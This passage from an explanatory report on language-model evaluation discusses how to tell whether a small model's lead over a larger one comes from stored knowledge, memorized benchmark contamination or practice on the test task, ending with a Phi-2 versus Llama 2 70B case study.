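Some answers will be right by luck. If a fifth of the hills in the test are in Canada, a model that always answers "Canada" will score 20% on them. To estimate the score from luck, the tester repeatedly shuffles the correct answers among questions of the same kind and scores the model's answers against them. If a model scores 36% on the real answers and averages 20% on the shuffled ones, it has stored roughly (36 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 20%, of the facts.

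Base models also allow a finer measurement, because the tester can read their probabilities. The tester compares the probability of the right year after a question that names the town with its probability after the same question about "a town in Maine". If the name raises the probability from 1% to 32%, the model has stored 5 bits about that town's founding, even if its first answer is still wrong. The probability should be that of the whole year, since some vocabularies split a year into several tokens.

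Li's line implies that the larger model should lead by about 27 points overall. With 100 questions in a tier, the margin of error on the difference is at most 14 points, so a gap that large would be clear even within one tier. If the small model does about as well as the larger one on common facts but worse on rare ones, limited storage is the likely reason. If it does about as well on rare facts too, its training data may have been unusually rich in facts or included the questions.

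The tester should run both models at the same numerical precision. People often shrink a very large model to fit their computer by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that using 8 bits per parameter barely reduced their models' capacity, but using 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. Those models had no unused capacity, so a model that does might lose less.

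### Knowledge and subtle understanding

Suppose a story contains the line "On the minister's last day, the president gave him a length of silk cord." Readers who know that Ottoman sultans had some of their ministers strangled with silk cords will take the gift as a threat, while others will just find it odd. As with the hook turn, a model that misses the allusion may lack only that fact.

A model can be familiar with a subject without having stored a particular fact about it. For the most prominent places and institutions in Li's data, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. Nearly every text about a famous museum names it, but few mention when it opened. Allusions often depend on such details, and a model could know a great deal about the Ottoman Empire without having stored the relevant fact about the silk cord.

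Other kinds of unstated meaning, such as the narrator's slip about the wallpaper, need no rare facts. If the main advantage of very large models is that they store more facts, a new small model should do worst on allusions, in-jokes and references to a particular period. It should compare well with them on irony and false beliefs that need only everyday knowledge.

A tester can check this by asking about the fact separately. To test the allusion, the tester continues the text with "The minister took it as a", and the model chooses between "threat" and "compliment". A second version replaces the silk cord with a silk tie, which makes "compliment" the better ending. The tester then repeats both versions with the fact about the sultans included in a list of unrelated facts.

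| Knows the fact when asked | Catches the allusion | Catches it with the fact supplied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It has the fact and uses it |
| Yes | No | Yes | It has the fact but doesn't apply it unprompted |
| No | No | Yes | It lacks only the fact |
| Yes or no | No | No | It can't make the inference |

A large store of facts doesn't guarantee understanding. Despite its size, GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance at interpreting implied answers when given no solved examples.

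A model can also use a word fluently without knowing what it means. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked 27 compressed post-trained models, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, to define 429 rare English words and write sentences containing each one. At the strongest compression, about 2.6 bits per parameter, models with under 2 billion parameters that were still usable gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before compression. Their ability to include the word in a sentence usually fell much less. Most models above 3 billion parameters kept both abilities.

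Before compression, one model with 1 billion parameters defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After compression, it answered that "dirge" was not an English word, yet wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". The prompt had supplied the word, so the model only had to copy it into a grammatical sentence. A reader who judges a story by its vocabulary could similarly credit a model with an allusion it doesn't understand.

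### What search tools change

A model doesn't need to store a fact that it can look up. In retrieval, software finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model only has to read the answer. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models could rely on their own memory only for well-known subjects and needed retrieval for the rest. With a search engine, even a small model could give the founding year of Eliot, so anyone measuring storage has to turn retrieval off.

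Search should help less with allusions, because nothing in the story marks the silk cord as worth looking up. A tester can measure how much this matters by giving each model the story in three ways: alone, with a passage about Ottoman executions among several irrelevant ones, and with the results of a search on the whole paragraph. If the small model catches the allusion only in the second case, it can use the fact but the search didn't find it. The added passages should state the fact without interpreting the story, or the model could copy the interpretation.

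Search helps even less when a model is writing the story. The model has to come up with the silk cord as a threat before it can search for it, and by then there is little left to look up.

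## When a smaller model scores higher because it has seen the test

A small model can give the founding year of Eliot, Maine, if its training text included the test question and its answer. That would earn it a point without showing that it has stored more facts than other models of its size. The same can happen in tests of arithmetic, programming or reading, so a new small model's lead over an old large one may come partly from having seen the test questions in training.

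### Copies, paraphrases and practice

Suppose a test includes this question: "Priya packs 4 boxes of 6 mugs and breaks 3 mugs. How many are left?" Training text can help a model answer it in three ways.

| Overlap | What the training text contains | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same question, with the answer 21 | The answer to this question |
| Paraphrase | "A shop receives 4 crates of 6 glasses, 3 of them cracked. How many can it sell?" | The steps that solve this question |
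| Practice | Thousands of other word problems with solutions | How to solve and set out such problems |

Copies and close paraphrases of test questions in a model's training data are contamination. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to describe practice on the kind of task being tested. They consider this legitimate but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

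Exact copies of test questions mostly come from the web, where people post benchmarks in code repositories and discuss the questions on forums. A developer can also add them to the training data by mistake. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3. The Olmo developers had reported scores on that test and have since fixed the error.

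Paraphrases of test questions can come from textbooks, translations and, increasingly, synthetic data. If a developer has a model rewrite a web page that contains a test question, a search for matching text will miss the new version. A model that has memorized a benchmark may also produce close variants of its questions when asked to write exercises.

Training on material that resembles a test is usually deliberate. The developers of Qwen 1.5 and a later version of OLMo-7B put instruction data into pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by checking which ones raised benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks web documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples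 and keeps the closest matches. Even the top documents were only moderately similar to any example, so a developer can steer training toward a test without including its questions.

A newer model's training data is more likely to include an old test. OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021, a year after GPT-3, so GPT-3 can't have trained on it. A model from 2026 may have trained on five years of copies, discussions and synthetic imitations of it.

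### How much contamination can add to a score

Suppose a model has seen 20% of a test's questions and answers those correctly 95% of the time. On questions it hasn't seen, it is right 60% of the time. Its score will be

0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 60% = 19% + 48% = 67%

An older, larger model that has seen none of the questions and gets 65% right would appear to be 2 points behind, although it is really 5 points ahead. If the seen questions are no easier than the others, the general rule is

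gain = share of questions seen × (accuracy on seen questions − accuracy on unseen questions)

A weak model can therefore gain more than a strong one from having seen test questions. If both have seen the same 20% of the questions, a model with a true accuracy of 30% gains 13 points, but one with a true accuracy of 90% gains only 1. A strong model could therefore have seen as much of the test as a weak one with almost no effect on its score.

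### Why the same exposure helps a larger model more

Larger models also memorize more of their training text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models repeated more of it word for word when they were larger, when the text had appeared more often, and when the prompt included more of it. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports 19% more memorization for a model ten times as large. Larger models also need fewer passes over a text to memorize 90% of it, according to *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022).

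In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how training on a test changes a model's score on it. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

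The models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model solved more than 0.04% of them. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than a developer is likely to include by accident.

Training for longer on new text weakened the effect of having seen test questions, and developers now train small models on a lot of text. But when test questions enter during mid-training, little new text follows to weaken their effect.

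A single copy of the test in the training data lowered the models' loss on its problems long before they could write out the solutions. Tests that compare probabilities, which suit base models well, may therefore be more sensitive to contamination than tests that require a written answer.

If two models trained on the same contaminated text, the larger one will tend to memorize more of the test answers. But if the smaller model is newer, its training data may contain many more copies of the test, which could easily outweigh its smaller capacity for memorization.

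### A new copy of an old test

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2024) looked for memorization by having people write a new version of GSM8K, called GSM1k. Its 1,205 problems require only basic arithmetic. No language model helped to write them, and the researchers kept them private.

Lower scores on GSM1k could mean that its problems are harder, so the team compared the two sets in several ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two models whose training data predates GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

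The table shows results for five base models. The last column shows their results when the solved examples in the prompt do not come from GSM8K.

| Base model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9% | 47.6% | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 76.7% | 74.8% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
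| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | 1.1 | −3.4 |

A post-trained model with 6 billion parameters had the largest drop, 8 points. Models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did not.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The rule for the gain from contamination supports this. If both Llama 3 models had seen 11% of GSM8K and answered 95% of those questions correctly, the smaller would have gained about 5.5 points and the larger about 1.6, close to their actual drops. But the drops depend so much on the prompt that they are only rough evidence about either model.

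Memorized questions do not explain all the drops. Scores tended to drop more for models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems, according to their developers, yet their scores barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected data resembling GSM8K or chose the checkpoint that scored best on it.

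They promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so it is no longer a safe test for the newest models.

### Paraphrases in the training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's public post-training data and a 1% sample of its public pretraining data for paraphrases of test questions. A program found the passages closest in meaning to each question, and a language model judged whether learning to solve each passage would be enough to solve the question.

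They found such matches for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. The filter used by GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for shared runs of 13 words, which a paraphrase rarely contains.

The MBPP figure sounds worse than it is. One problem in the benchmark asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will include several such functions. A model that learns to write one from ordinary code has learned something useful, but its score on that problem reflects how common the task is rather than how well the model handles new problems.

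To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3's post-trained 7-billion-parameter model, training it further on a small set of paraphrased problems from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. The paraphrases covered half of the test's problems. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half they had not paraphrased. It did not rise on another collection of detective puzzles, but the model was close to guessing on those, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

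The researchers then tested a more realistic level of contamination on three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are paraphrases of any given MBPP problem, and added paraphrases of MuSR problems at that rate. After ten passes over the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained without the paraphrases. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the uncontaminated version got worse.

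A small model trained on hundreds of murder mysteries like those in an old test may also do well on a newly written one, yet miss what is implied in a different kind of story. This weakens the case for using new questions in the style of the old test. A tester should therefore change the format as well as the content.

Memorized answers can also raise a model's score when the test questions are reworded. For *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four options and a code that identified the task. Nothing in the task revealed which option was right. He trained two versions of each model, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, then compared its accuracy on the half it had seen answers for with its accuracy on the other half. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points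 on paraphrased ones.

The small models of Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues lost their entire gain when the questions were paraphrased, probably because they had to reproduce a whole solution from memory. Singh's models only had to connect a code with an option, and the code stayed the same when the questions were reworded. A drop on reworded questions is therefore good evidence of memorization, but a model may have memorized the test even if its score doesn't drop.

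Singh tested two models, with 7 and 31 billion parameters. The larger model gained more on database tasks (10.7 points against 3.2) but less on Python tasks (4.3 against 7.2). These results are weak evidence about the effect of size, because he used different settings for the two models.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues controlled for differences in practice by giving every model more practice on the test tasks. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report adding instruction data to pretraining. Before the extra practice, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K than older models with the same training compute.

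The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' small remaining advantage was not statistically significant. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the rankings.

The format of the questions explains much of the difference on MMLU. When the researchers scored the full text of each answer instead of a letter, newer models had no significant advantage. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in the usual full-answer format, but gained a large one when the researchers turned the questions into letter choices. Memorized answers can't easily explain a lead that appears only when the format changes.

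The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Practice with multiple-choice questions teaches a model few of the facts in MMLU, so it mostly removes differences in familiarity with the format. But 600,000 worked problems also teach mathematics. An older model that catches up after this training may have learned a skill the newer one already had, so equal scores after the training don't show that the two were equally good at mathematics before it.

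The choice of practice data also matters. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative requires only one solved example. The model first practices on that example with reinforcement learning, then on the test questions without their answers, where it is rewarded whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often.

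With this method, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored nearly as high as versions fine-tuned for reasoning, which had led it by 27 points on average. Models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 still scored higher than the base model.

These comparisons matched models by training compute, not size. Training a small model on a lot of text can take as much compute as training an older, larger one, and the results suggest that two such models would score about the same after equal practice. If the small model took far less compute to train and still outscores the larger one, practice is a more likely reason.

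### Detecting contamination without the training data

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model itself. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests four kinds of detector:

- Generation-based detectors give the model part of a question and check whether it reproduces the rest.
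- Perturbation-based detectors compare its behavior on the original question and an altered version.
- Reference-based detectors compare its probabilities with those of another model.
- Reference-free detectors use only the model's own probabilities.

Min-K% Prob, a well-known reference-free method, looks at the tokens in a text that a model rates least probable. Memorized text usually has fewer very improbable tokens than new text. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the method works well for exact copies and worse for paraphrases. Singh notes that detection can become harder after post-training, which is one reason to test the base model if it is available.

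Another method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in random orders. If the model has never seen the test, the published order is no more likely to rank first than any random shuffle, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking above all of 99 shuffles. The rate of false alarms is therefore known, but the method detects only copies that keep the questions in order.

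Different methods of detecting contamination can produce very different estimates. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined 513 MMLU questions. A text search flagged 13.8% of them as contaminated, while a test that asked six models to reconstruct hidden parts of the questions flagged 72.5% on average. The second figure includes partial reconstructions, and a model that knows a subject well can often guess part of a question about it. Accuracy fell by 7 points on average when 100 questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly, but indirect questions may also be harder for a model that has never seen the originals.

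Without the training data, a detector can provide good evidence that a model has seen exact copies, but it can't show that a model is free of contamination. Even when the detector is right, it doesn't measure how many points the exposure added, as the Llemma models show. To compare two models, it is usually more useful to measure how their scores change on new material.

### A procedure for separating the explanations

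A new small base model may outscore an old large one on a published test. The table shows what to expect from the small model if its lead comes mainly from better general training, memorized test material, or practice on the task.

| Check | Better training | Memorized material | Practice on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Keeps its lead | Loses some or all of its lead | Keeps its lead |
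| Paraphrases of the old questions | Keeps its lead | Often loses some of its lead | Keeps its lead |
| Equal practice, then new questions | Keeps most of its lead | Has little or no lead | Loses most of its lead |
| Loss on text newer than both models | About equal to the large model's, or lower | Can be clearly higher | Can be clearly higher |
| Rare facts | Trails by about as much as its size suggests | Does much better on published questions than on new ones | Trails by about as much as its size suggests |
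| Unstated meaning in new texts | Does about as well as its lead suggests | Falls behind | Falls behind, unless it practiced on similar texts |

More than one explanation can be true, so the tester should record how many points of the lead each check removes.

People should write the new questions after the cutoff dates of both models' training data, and the tester should check that they are as hard as the old ones. With about 1,200 questions in each version and scores near 50%, the difference between two models' drops in score from old to new questions has a margin of error of up to 5.7 points. Reducing it to 3 points could take 4,300 questions in each version, though fewer are enough if the models tend to miss the same questions.

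The tester should write two new versions of an arithmetic problem, one with different numbers and one with different wording. If a model fails only when the numbers change, it may have memorized the answer.

If all the models are given equal practice before the test, the practice data must not contain the test questions or close variants. The choice of data can change the scores a lot, so the tester should repeat the check with data from a different source. For multiple-choice tests, scoring the full answers instead of the letters takes much less work than giving the models practice, and it removes the advantage of being used to answering with letters.

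The tester measures each model's loss, in bits per byte, on several kinds of recent writing, including fiction. If the large model predicts every kind clearly better but still scores lower on the benchmark, the small model's advantage is probably limited to a narrow range of tasks. If the losses are close, the tester learns little from this check, partly because the models may use different vocabularies.

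**Rare facts.** If a small model does well on the published questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* but poorly on new questions about equally obscure subjects, it has probably trained on the published ones. If it also does well on the new ones, it has an unusually large store of facts for its size.

The paired texts described earlier, which test whether a model grasps unstated meaning, work well here because a tester can easily write new ones. They also measure the ability that users attribute to very large models, which an arithmetic score does not.

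### Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B

Microsoft released Phi-2, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters, in December 2023, five months after Meta released Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B, which is mid-sized by the labels used here, has 26 times as many parameters as Phi-2. Zhang and colleagues tested both.

| Prompt | Test | Phi-2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GSM8K | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| Standard | GSM1k | 50.4% | 54.4% |
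| Alternative | GSM8K | 55.2% | 57.2% |
| Alternative | GSM1k | 51.8% | 58.5% |

With the standard prompt, Phi-2 scores 1.4 points higher than Llama 2 70B on the published test, GSM8K, and 4 points lower on the new one. The 1.4-point lead is too small to mean much. Phi-2 dropped 5.5 points more than Llama 2 70B, which is about equal to the margin of error. With the alternative prompt, Phi-2 is behind on both tests, and further behind on the new one.

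These results suggest that material similar to GSM8K raised Phi-2's score somewhat. If its entire drop came from memorized questions, and it answered 95% of those correctly, it would have memorized about 14% of the test based on the standard prompt's results, or 8% based on the alternative prompt's. Both models were released well after GSM8K, so their different release dates don't explain why only Phi-2 would have benefited.

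However, most of Phi-2's score does not come from memorization. Llama 2 13B, with almost five times as many parameters, scored 23.6% on GSM8K and 24.6% on GSM1k with the standard prompt. Phi-2's lead shrinks from 33 points to 26 on the new problems. Either better training or practice on word problems could account for those 26 points, and we can't distinguish the two by testing on new word problems.

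| Check | Result for Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|
| New questions | Phi-2 loses ground with both prompts |
| Paraphrases | No result found |
| Equal practice | No result found |
| Loss on text newer than both models | No result found |
| Rare facts | No result found |
| Unstated meaning | No result found |

The most informative next check would be to give Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B equal practice. Phi-2 was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly 1/37 of the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. If scores after equal practice depend mainly on compute, as they did for the 56 models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested, Phi-2 should score well below Llama 2 70B. If it scored about as well, its training data would have given it something that practice alone does not.

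Loss on newer text would be a useful second check. Based on size and token count alone, the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, with either set of constants, predicts that Phi-2's loss will be about 0.18 higher than Llama 2 70B's. A gap that large should be easy to see in bits per byte. A much smaller gap would suggest that Phi-2's training data, much of it synthetic, made it better at predicting text in general, not just at solving word problems.
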